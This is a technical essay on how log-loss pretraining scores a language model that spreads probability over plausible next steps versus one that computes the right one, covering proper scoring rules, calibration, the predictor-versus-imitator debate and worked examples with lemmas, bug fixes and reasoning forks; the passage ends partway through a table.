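# Hedging or solving: what log-loss training rewards when the next reasoning step is hard to work out

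## What are hedging and solving, and how does log loss score them?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining. They have a neural network predict what comes next at every point in a very large body of writing, and adjust it to give a higher probability to what actually came next. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the penalty that guides these adjustments.

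Much of the writing contains reasoning that took its author some effort. Suppose an author is about to cite a lemma (a smaller result from earlier in the paper) in a proof, and eight lemmas look plausible. A predictor can *hedge*, which means spreading probability over the plausible continuations without computing which one is right, for example by giving each lemma one eighth. Or it can *solve*, which means doing the computation that singles out the right continuation (here, checking which lemma gives the next step) and then placing most of the probability on it. It can also do only part of the computation. A quick check may show that four of the lemmas concern the wrong kind of object, and a model that rules those out and stops there is hedging over the other four.

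### Next-token prediction

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. In next-token prediction, the model takes all the earlier tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in it. If the citation "Lemma 5" takes three tokens, its probability is the product of three token probabilities and its log loss is the sum of three token log losses, so the citation can be treated as a single choice among eight.

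The network produces each set of probabilities in a forward pass, a single run from input to output. This is all the computation available between reading the last token and predicting the next, though it can draw on results from earlier tokens. The pass has the same number of steps whether the next token is a comma or part of a hard lemma. The DEEPSEEK example shows how limiting this can be. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary allowed, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought (reasoning text before the answer), spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct count of 1. Ordinary pretraining leaves no room for such scratch work, because the model always has to predict the next token the author wrote.

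Pretraining also uses teacher forcing, which means that at every step the model sees the true earlier text, whatever it predicted itself. Suppose the model gave Lemma 5 one chance in eight and the author cited Lemma 5. The model incurs the loss for that prediction, then reads "Lemma 5" as part of the text, and the following line, which applies the lemma, may be easy to predict from there. When a finished model writes its own proof, it reads back its own output, so a wrong lemma stays in. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) stresses this distinction and calculates that, with an error chance of 0.01 per token, a model writing 200 tokens has a chance above 0.86 of making at least one error. Teacher-forced training doesn't penalize this accumulation of errors. Hedging over the lemmas adds loss at the lemma, but the model then sees the correct lemma before it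 predicts the next line.

A fork is a point where several continuations are plausible and the choice shapes what follows. Forks seem to be a small minority of tokens. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which the uncertainty in models' written reasoning was mostly in a small subset of forking tokens, and most tokens had little.

### Log loss

If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is 1.443 bits.) The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits at 1/8. At 0.99 it is about 0.0145 bits, so raising the probability further can barely reduce the loss.

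The loss from a confident wrong answer has no such limit. If a model puts 0.99 on the wrong lemma and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other seven, the lemma the author cited gets a probability of 1/700, and the loss is about 9.5 bits. If the cited lemma had a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Statisticians call such a score local. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, cite a 1979 proof that the logarithmic score is the only local score, up to rescaling and added constants, that also rewards honest probabilities. They think this is the main reason language modelling settled on it, since there are far too many possible texts to use a score that needs the whole distribution.

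Wu and colleagues rewrite the same loss as a reward, to compare it with reinforcement learning. The true token gets a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and every other token gets zero. The other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. So a wrong lemma that is nearly right gets no more reward than an absurd one. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its prediction. A model that derived the need for Lemma 5 has the same loss as one that only learned that this author often uses Lemma 5, if both gave it a probability of 0.9.

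### Why an unsolved step calls for a hedge

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. For log loss the proof is short. Let $q_i$ be the true probability that lemma $i$ comes next and $p_i$ the probability that the model reports. The expected loss is

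$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 p_i \;=\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i \;+\; \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum after the equals sign is the entropy of $q$, which does not depend on $p$. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives this decomposition for scoring rules in general.

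In the lemma case, suppose that nothing the model has computed favours any of the eight. Bluffing then looks like this:

| Prediction | Loss if the favoured lemma is right | Loss otherwise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on each lemma | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 1/2 on one, 1/14 on each other | 1 bit | 3.81 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 0.99 on one, 1/700 on each other | 0.01 bits | 9.45 bits | 8.27 bits |

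Right-or-wrong grading scores these predictions differently from log loss. If a grader gives 1 point for the correct lemma and 0 for anything else, a model's expected score is an eighth of a point whichever row of the table it draws its answer from. Once one lemma looks even slightly more likely than the others, the best policy is to name it every time. Kalai and colleagues prove that answering "I don't know" is never optimal under such grading.

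In the forecasting literature, "hedging" can also mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the forecasting software package scoringrules, notes that proper scores "discourage hedging", where a hedge is a report that differs from what the forecaster believes. By contrast, the hedge over eight lemmas is an honest report by a predictor that has not found the answer.

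The "true probability" depends on what information the predictor is taken to have. If only Lemma 5 works, the text above the citation already determines which lemma is cited, and a predictor with unlimited computing power would put $q = 1$ on Lemma 5 (leaving aside authors' mistakes). Waghmare and Ziegel state a version of propriety for forecasts that depend on some information $x$: the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the distribution of the outcome given $x$. If $x$ is the full text of the proof, the best forecast is the solution. If $x$ is only what a forward pass has extracted from the text, the best forecast may be a hedge. Time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable to a predictor with a fixed computing budget, makes this second reading precise. I see no conflict between the two readings.

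The two readings are compatible because a correct solution always has a lower loss than a hedge, and an honest hedge has a lower expected loss than a bluff.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. For example, claims it makes at 70% are right 70% of the time. Log loss pushes models towards calibration. In a simple argument for this, Kalai and colleagues take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and renormalise. The size of the loss's slope with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true frequency. If there is a gap, a small rescaling lowers the loss, and training should find that rescaling.

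Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested how well this holds in practice. They asked models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trivia and mathematics questions, sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped the responses by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly always well calibrated when they had to answer at once, even on mathematics problems. When the same models reasoned first, their calibration on mathematics broke down. On grade-school problems they were unexpectedly underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can correct its confidence only if it can tell in advance which answers it is likely to give, and that it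 usually cannot do this before a long calculation.

Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of solving. Among the base models that answered at once, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and models under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Hedging lacks what weather forecasters call sharpness, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the concentration of a forecast. They note that a weather forecast based on historical averages for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness. Putting one eighth on each lemma is likewise calibrated but not sharp.

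### Two reasons for being unsure

The eight lemmas in the example could look plausible for two reasons. Several of them may work and the author chose one, or only one may work and the model has not found out which. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data, and the second is called epistemic, meaning that it lies in the predictor. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. The next token after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is largely settled, so any doubt comes from the model's lack of knowledge. But "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and the model would remain uncertain about the next token however good it became.

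We cannot tell which kind of uncertainty a model has from the probabilities alone, since it puts one eighth on each lemma in both cases. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where a small model was unsure and the large one nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. In Wikipedia articles, such tokens tended to be dates, people and technical vocabulary. Simple linear classifiers reading the small model's internal activations could identify the tokens on which the large model would be confident, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that models carry some internal trace of the difference. But as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, the large model has epistemic uncertainty too. This matters for proofs, because if neither model can work out the lemma, the method groups that step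 with free choices of wording.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, and the lemma case gives one reason to agree: "epistemic" covers both missing facts and unfinished computation. Kalai and colleagues discuss birthdays that appear once or never in the training data, which a model can't work out from the earlier text however long it thinks. But it can work out the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK from the question alone. For the choice between hedging and solving, the useful distinction is between uncertainty that more computation on the earlier text would remove and irreducible uncertainty, which it would not.

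Authors also make mistakes. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes the probability that a text will contain some continuation from the probability that the continuation is the right response. Log loss scores predictions of what the author wrote, so if one author in twenty cites the wrong lemma at this point, the best prediction puts 5% on wrong lemmas even after the model has solved the step.

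How much solving can lower the loss depends on how many of the eight lemmas would work. If all eight would work and the author picked one at random, the loss stays at 3 bits however long the model analyzes the problem. If three would work, full analysis lowers the expected loss to about 1.58 bits, and if only one would, nearly to zero. A model that hedges well has already lowered its loss by narrowing a whole vocabulary to eight candidates, without checking a single lemma. How much does training still reward such a model for solving?

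## Why might prediction force a model to solve problems, and what is the objection?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. A predictor has to put probability on the exact words that one particular person wrote, whereas an imitator only has to write something that a person might plausibly have written. He was responding to the argument that language models can't become more capable than humans because imitating human text takes only the abilities of the humans who wrote it. If he is right, training can still reward solving after a model has learned to hedge well.

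### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, but the predictor sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the first prime. The second prime is easy, because teacher forcing gives the predictor the correct first prime and it can divide. If the primes have 300 digits, a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all 300-digit primes has a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first one, while a predictor that can factor the product has almost no loss.

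He gives a similar example with hash functions, which turn a text into a short, random-looking string. Computing a hash is fast, but for a good hash function, the only known way to recover the text is roughly to guess texts and hash each one. If a web page prints each hash before its original text, the predictor has to work out the text from the hash.

Cryptographers assume that factoring large numbers and inverting good hash functions are hard for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved either. A proof that some function is easy to compute but hard to invert would settle the unsolved P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If someone found a fast way to factor, predicting the list might take little more work than writing it, which would weaken the example.

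Yudkowsky's other examples don't need this assumption. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while the predictor has to forecast what they found. A person may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in one forward pass per token. A predictor also gains by knowing which mistakes a particular writer will make. His most extreme case is a mind that has read everything you posted online and assigns a 20% probability to the next nonsense word you invent.

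In these cases, unlike the list of primes, the earlier text may not determine what comes next. Even a perfect reasoner can't always deduce an experiment's results from its methods section, so some of the loss can't be removed by better reasoning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor's report describes a patient with confusion and tremors and is about to give the blood ammonia level. The doctor only had to copy down a measurement, but the model has to predict it. The model gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words, and the next word turns out to be "normal". Its loss is 2.3 bits, and training slightly adjusts its parameters to make "normal" more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such adjustments to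 produce medical knowledge. But the best prediction from the symptoms alone may still be a hedge between "elevated" and "normal".

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more familiar example in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, recorded the day after GPT-4's release, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name, which the model has to predict as the next word.

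The novelist can choose the murderer first and then write clues that fit, so she doesn't need to deduce anything. The maker of the prime list likewise starts with the primes. The predictor has only the clues and must reason back to the murderer.

The model can also hedge. If there are eight suspects and it gives each a probability of one eighth, its loss is 3 bits. A model trained on many mysteries may have learned that the obvious suspect is rarely guilty, and can get its loss below 3 bits without using any clues. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. This is plausible for a nearly perfect predictor. Understanding would also lower an imperfect predictor's loss, but so can general patterns like the one about obvious suspects.

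Huang thought the example showed that prediction requires a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever was more cautious. He said that the models did not yet reason as well as they did some other things, that asking them to think out loud was extremely effective, and that it was not yet clear how far the basic network would go.

### What follows from Yudkowsky's argument

The central conclusion, that the objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, is valid. If more computation would identify the next token, a model that did it would have a lower expected loss, even if no human could do it. But a model won't necessarily acquire that ability. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT obviously wouldn't factor products of large primes, and the supplement to his book says that nobody knows whether language models can learn enough to automate science.

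The post also makes a stronger claim, that GPTs are training on a task "harder than being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a physicist looking for the Higgs boson has to predict the combined output of a huge number of particle collisions. Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. According to a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he meant only that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task, which is a weaker claim and a true one.

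The objective also rewards predicting what people wrote, which may differ from the best answer. A commenter called titotal imagined a model that had learned only from human chess games. It would gain by predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves, including his errors, and the chess program Stockfish would crush it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give outcomes before causes. If each game record named the winner first, he argued, one could get superhuman play by starting a record with "White wins". But by Bayes' rule,

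$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{White wins}) = \frac{P(\text{move})\,P(\text{White wins} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{White wins})}.$$

A perfect predictor of these games would therefore favour the moves that helped humans beat other humans, but give almost no probability to a brilliant move that humans almost never play. Shlomi's general point about order is sound, and the list of primes depends on it.

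### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post that predictors would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but objected that GPT was nowhere near that limit. When a task allows almost endless improvement, the difficulty of doing it perfectly is little guide to the abilities of a model that does it moderately well. He thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

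He illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cryptosystem. (The encryption has to include some randomness, or you could encrypt each of the three moves yourself and see which one matches.) To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained system wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its abilities from the difficulty of perfect play.

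Under log loss, the same player would put one third on each of the opponent's moves and lose 1.58 bits per game. Breaking the encryption would eliminate this loss, so log loss does reward solving the problem, but a model can train on the game indefinitely without ever getting below 1.58 bits.

### Does training follow the incentive?

Kulveit thought that the limits on predictors mattered more than the difficulty of the task. A predictor has to allocate limited computation to reduce its errors, a problem that the theory of time-bounded prediction makes precise. It may need little computation to predict a writer's systematic errors by reproducing the process behind them. Predicting random slips could take a vast amount of computation for very little gain, so a predictor that uses its resources well would not try. In Kulveit's view, knowing what a loss function rewards tells us very little about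 what a system will do. For example, people would gain from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but they can't.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that Kulveit was considering the lowest possible loss, while Yudkowsky's argument was about the gradient at roughly human ability. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters lowers the loss fastest. If that direction still leads to greater ability, training doesn't stop at roughly human level.

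This saves the argument only where small improvements in ability lower the loss. In factoring large numbers, they mostly don't. If a product ends in 7, the first prime can still end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, with about equal probability. A network that has learned half of a factoring method may predict the prime no better than one that has learned none of it, and then the gradient doesn't push it toward learning the other half. The same is true of encrypted rock-paper-scissors. So Yudkowsky's clearest examples of prediction being harder than writing are poor examples of abilities that training would produce.

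Medical reports are better examples because each small improvement in a model's grasp of liver disease gives slightly better probabilities for the ammonia level, which lowers the loss a little. Choosing among eight lemmas is probably in between. Ruling out four lowers the loss by one bit, but the final check may have several steps, and the loss may not fall further until the model can do all of them.

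AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (July 2026) restates the argument with an example in which doctors record cases of a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". According to the newsletter, a network eventually has to build a theory of the disease to keep improving. The gradient could plausibly lead there, since each regularity the model learns about the patients slightly improves its predictions, but whether it does is an empirical question. The newsletter also mentions that an old Llama model answered that half a cube has three faces, while modern models answer correctly. That is weak evidence about prediction, because modern models have also had a great deal of other training.

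In this debate, "human level" can refer to prediction or to problem solving. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* compared people with models on how often their top guess was right and on perplexity, which is the exponential of the log loss. Humans were consistently worse than relatively small models on both, although people at the time generally considered language models worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. A model can therefore pass the human level in prediction well before it does in problem solving. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested a reason. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but the training loss counts the word "rainy" just as much.

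### Predicting people or copying their steps

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people say, or *by* predicting what people say. In the first case, it works out the answer internally and uses it to predict the text. In the second, it has learned the steps that people write down and reaches correct answers by producing those steps. The loss function alone doesn't settle this. Christiano considered the question empirical because he expected AI to transform the world well before models got near the limit, where copying would be of little use.

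He proposed asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. Better answers from the second method would suggest that some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to be better in some ways, since models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news that people lack. However, writing out the reasoning also gives the model more forward passes, so an improvement could come from the extra computation as well as from the copied steps.

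How much of the working a mathematical proof shows affects where a model learns to solve problems. If the author writes out every step, each may be fairly easy to predict from the last, and a model can learn the whole method without making a large leap. But if the author checks eight lemmas on scratch paper and prints only the citation, the model has no steps to copy.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander warns against inferring what a model is thinking from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. He is addressing people who dismiss models as "just" predictors, but his warning applies equally to the inference that a model must be solving problems because solving them would lower its loss.

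### No reward for room to think

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* (Habryka and dxu, 2024), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the pretraining text is fixed. Under teacher forcing, the model reads and predicts only the author's tokens. Suppose a model would predict the lemma much better if it could first write "Let me check the conditions of each one". If the author didn't write that sentence, giving it a high probability only takes probability away from the words the author did write. The model never reads the sentence, so it can't make up for that loss by predicting the lemma better. Habryka's own example is a model that would benefit from restating a long problem every few thousand tokens. If people don't do this in the training text, the model won't learn to do it.

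This is correct about the tokens a model writes, but training also affects how the model prepares for later tokens. Later predictions use the network's internal results from earlier positions, and *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, stresses that training adjusts the computation at all those positions together. A model can therefore gain by preparing for the lemma internally while it processes the earlier lines of the proof.

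Habryka and dxu disagreed about how much this limits a finished model. Habryka described current models as "1-token reasoners". dxu thought short pieces of reasoning might still combine into long ones, citing the game-playing program AlphaZero, which trained on searches of 800 positions but kept playing better as it searched more. Habryka replied that he would accept the argument if language models had directly learned to reason over 2,048 tokens, but he believed training had taught them to reason about only one token at a time. They agreed that a little reinforcement learning could change this, and Habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to restate the problem to itself.

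## How much credit can a predictor earn without solving the problem?

A model can earn most of the available credit for predicting a lemma before it checks whether any lemma works. Suppose the author of a proof can cite any of 100,000 lemmas in a large library, and only one of them gives the next step. A model that gives every lemma the same probability has a loss of $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits. A model that recognises the topic, the notation and the kind of statement the author needs may be able to narrow the choice to eight. If it gives each of those one eighth, its loss is 3 bits. It has saved 13.6 of the 16.6 bits, or about 82%, and solving would save the other 18%. (All the numbers in the lemma, bug and fork examples are illustrations. Gains measured on real text may be quite different.)

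The eight lemmas are the model's *candidate set*, the K continuations that still look plausible before it solves the problem. The 3 bits are the *remaining gain*, the amount by which solving the problem would still reduce the loss once the model hedges as well as it can.

The 82% depends on the size of the library. With 1,000 lemmas, picking blindly has a loss of about 10 bits, and hedging over eight lemmas earns only 70% of the credit. Solving the problem would remove the remaining 3 bits of loss in both cases, so those 3 bits are the better measure of what a model that already hedges well could gain.

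### A bug with five plausible fixes

Candidates are rarely all equally likely. Suppose a program crashes, and a model has seen enough similar crashes to give five possible fixes probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If these match how often programmers make each fix, the expected loss is the entropy of the five probabilities:

$$0.5\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.15\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.15} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.05\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.05} \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

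Giving each of the five fixes a probability of one fifth would result in a loss of 2.32 bits. Knowing which fixes are common therefore lowers the loss by 0.4 bits, without any analysis of this particular program.

Solving the bug may not remove all of the 1.92 bits, because several fixes may be valid. Suppose the most common fix, a check that skips bad input, always works. In each crash, exactly one of the other four also works, because it repairs the cause, and programmers choose equally often between the two working fixes. (This matches the five probabilities if the other four fixes work in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of such crashes.) A model that fully analysed the program would know which two fixes work but would still lose an irreducible 1 bit on the programmer's choice, so solving the bug would save only 0.92 bits.

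Thrampoulidis's *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* describes the same kind of floor for any training set. "Doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" may follow the words "She is excellent at her role as a", and the average loss there can't go below the entropy of the continuations in the data. But a long proof probably appears in the training set with only one continuation. The floor at its lemma is then zero, and a large enough network could get close to it by memorising the citation. This would lower the training loss without solving anything, but it wouldn't help with a new proof.

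### Solving some of the time

Many models will be able to solve a step only some of the time. Suppose a model has a method that picks the right lemma with probability $a$, and it can't tell when the pick is wrong. Its best prediction puts $a$ on the pick and divides the other $1-a$ equally among the remaining $K-1$ candidates. Its expected loss is

$$L(a) = H(a) + (1-a)\log_2(K-1), \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

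The first term, $H(a)$, is the uncertainty about whether the pick is right. The second is the extra cost, when the pick is wrong, of not knowing which other candidate is right. For eight lemmas, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of the pick | Expected loss | Saving over hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 3.00 bits | 0 |
| 25% | 2.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 2.40 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 75% | 1.51 bits | 1.49 bits |
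| 90% | 0.75 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 99% | 0.11 bits | 2.89 bits |

A model that is right half the time is four times as accurate as chance, but it has achieved only a fifth of the remaining gain. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 90% reduces the loss by another 1.65 bits.

The same expression appears in Fano's inequality, a result from the early 1950s that relates a predictor's error rate to its uncertainty. Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, writes it as an exact maximum. If a predictor reports honest probabilities and its top choice is right with probability $a$, its expected loss is at most $L(a)$, so the table gives the highest possible loss at each accuracy. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives a formula, due to Kovalevskij, for the lowest possible loss. At 50%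 accuracy, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit and the highest is 2.40 bits.

The difference comes from how much information the model has about its own picks. A model that always puts half its probability on one lemma, spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, and is right half the time loses 2.40 bits. A model that solves three sevenths of the cases with certainty and spreads its probability evenly over all eight lemmas in the rest is also right half the time, but loses only 1.71 bits. A model that always rules out six wrong lemmas and splits its probability evenly between the last two loses 1 bit. Right-or-wrong grading would give all three the same score.

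### The first steps towards a solution

The table shows almost no saving just above chance. To see why, differentiate the loss with respect to accuracy:

$$\frac{dL}{da} = \log_2\frac{1-a}{a(K-1)}.$$

At $a = 1/K$, the fraction is 1 and the slope is zero. If the accuracy is $1/K + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small advantage over chance, the saving comes from the second-order term:

$$\log_2 K - L(a) \;\approx\; \frac{K^2}{2\ln 2\,(K-1)}\,\delta^2.$$

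For eight lemmas, the reduction in loss is about $6.6\,\delta^2$ bits, where $\delta$ is the accuracy above chance. An accuracy of 13.5%, one percentage point above chance, reduces the loss by about 0.00065 bits, or 0.02% of the remaining gain. Doubling the advantage to two points roughly quadruples the reduction, to 0.0025 bits.

A model with a small advantage should move only a little probability to its favourite lemma, and each unit of probability it moves reduces the expected loss only slightly. Both amounts are proportional to the advantage, so the total reduction is proportional to the advantage squared.

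Economists have studied a similar pattern. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) discusses an influential 1984 paper in which Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the value of information is often non-concave, meaning that over some range each further piece of information is worth more than the last. Whether this happens depends partly on the decision-maker's objective.

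In the lemma case, a model that can always rule out one wrong lemma raises its accuracy to 14.3% and lowers its loss from 3 to 2.81 bits, a saving of 0.19 bits. A faint preference with the same accuracy saves only about 0.002 bits. The first steps towards solving the problem therefore earn almost nothing if they only make one candidate look slightly better, but they can earn a fair amount if they definitely eliminate candidates. Checking whether a lemma concerns the right kind of object eliminates candidates, whereas doing half of a long calculation may give no clue about the answer.

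A model that has begun to solve problems can also do worse than one that hedges, if it puts too much probability on its answers. Suppose it puts 0.99 on one of the eight lemmas and splits the rest evenly among the others. Its loss is 0.01 bits if the pick is right and 9.45 if it is wrong, so the average is 4.73 bits when picks are right half the time. Hedging evenly over all eight would give a loss of 3 bits, and putting 0.5 on the pick, which matches its accuracy, would average 2.40. Even with 0.9 on the pick, the average is 3.14 bits. A pick at 0.99 must be right about 68% of the time to match hedging.

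A new method therefore lowers the loss only if the model also learns roughly how reliable the method is. This probably isn't a large obstacle in pretraining, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately. But a model with an unreliable method should still keep most of its hedge.

### Ten forks in one proof

Teacher forcing also keeps the penalty for hedging small in longer reasoning. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) defines the loss on a text as the average, over all positions, of $-\log p$ for the next token given the preceding tokens of the data. Those preceding tokens are the author's, so each fork adds to the loss only once, however much of the later text depends on it.

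Suppose a proof of 2,000 tokens has ten forks. Each fork has three options that look equally plausible, and only one path through all ten leads to a proof. A model that hedges at every fork loses $10 \times \log_2 3 \approx 15.8$ bits, which is 0.008 bits a token. If the same model writes its own proof by sampling from its probabilities, it has to choose correctly ten times in a row. The chance of this is 1 in $3^{10}$, so on average it finds the right path once in 59,049 tries. (A model that can recognise a wrong turn and go back will need fewer.)

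The total loss does reflect this difficulty, because $2^{15.85}$ is about 59,049. Each further bit that solving would save doubles the number of tries. If two of the three options at each fork would work, and authors chose between them equally often, a solver would still lose 10 bits on the authors' choices. Solving would then save only 5.85 bits, and a hedging sampler would succeed about once in 58 tries. Averaging the loss over 2,000 tokens, most of them easy, makes the forks look unimportant. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the same problem with averaging a model's uncertainty over a piece of reasoning, because a path through several difficult forks can get about the same average as a simple one.

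Figures from OpenAI give a rough sense of how small 0.008 bits is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity (average log loss per token) of the company's base models. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If every text had ten such forks, solving them all would lower the loss by as much as a quarter of a year's progress at the older pace if the figures are in nats, or just over a third if they are in bits. At the newer pace, the same reduction would take two or three weeks. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that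 a change of tokenizer may have affected the figures.

Real reasoning has far more than ten uncertain tokens in 2,000. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics. The entropy of the model's prediction was below 0.01 for just over half the tokens and above 0.672 (about 1 bit, if the figures are in nats) for 20%. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which can take an argument in a new direction. When the researchers made the model favour its most likely options more strongly at the high-entropy tokens, its scores fell much further than when they did this at the other tokens. This suggests that keeping several options open at these points helps a model that samples its reasoning.

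However, much of this uncertainty may be about wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped plan the argument, and that many of the others were variations in phrasing or calculation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in earlier work on whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks in the reasoning or only a model's uncertainty. If human-written text is similar, the forks that matter for a proof account for only a small part of the loss, even on uncertain tokens.

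### Frequency times bits

The case for solving is much stronger when we add up the gain over a whole training corpus. A network can use the same skill in many places, so the total gain from a skill is the number of times it helps multiplied by the bits it saves each time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory of training on this idea. They assume that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. If skill $k$ helps on a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, and learning it lowers the average loss on those tokens from $b_k$ to $a_k$, the gain per token of the corpus is

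$$p_k\,(b_k - a_k).$$

Here is an illustration for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens:

| What the model learns | Times it helps | Bits saved each time | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about commas | 500 billion | 0.05 | 25 billion bits |
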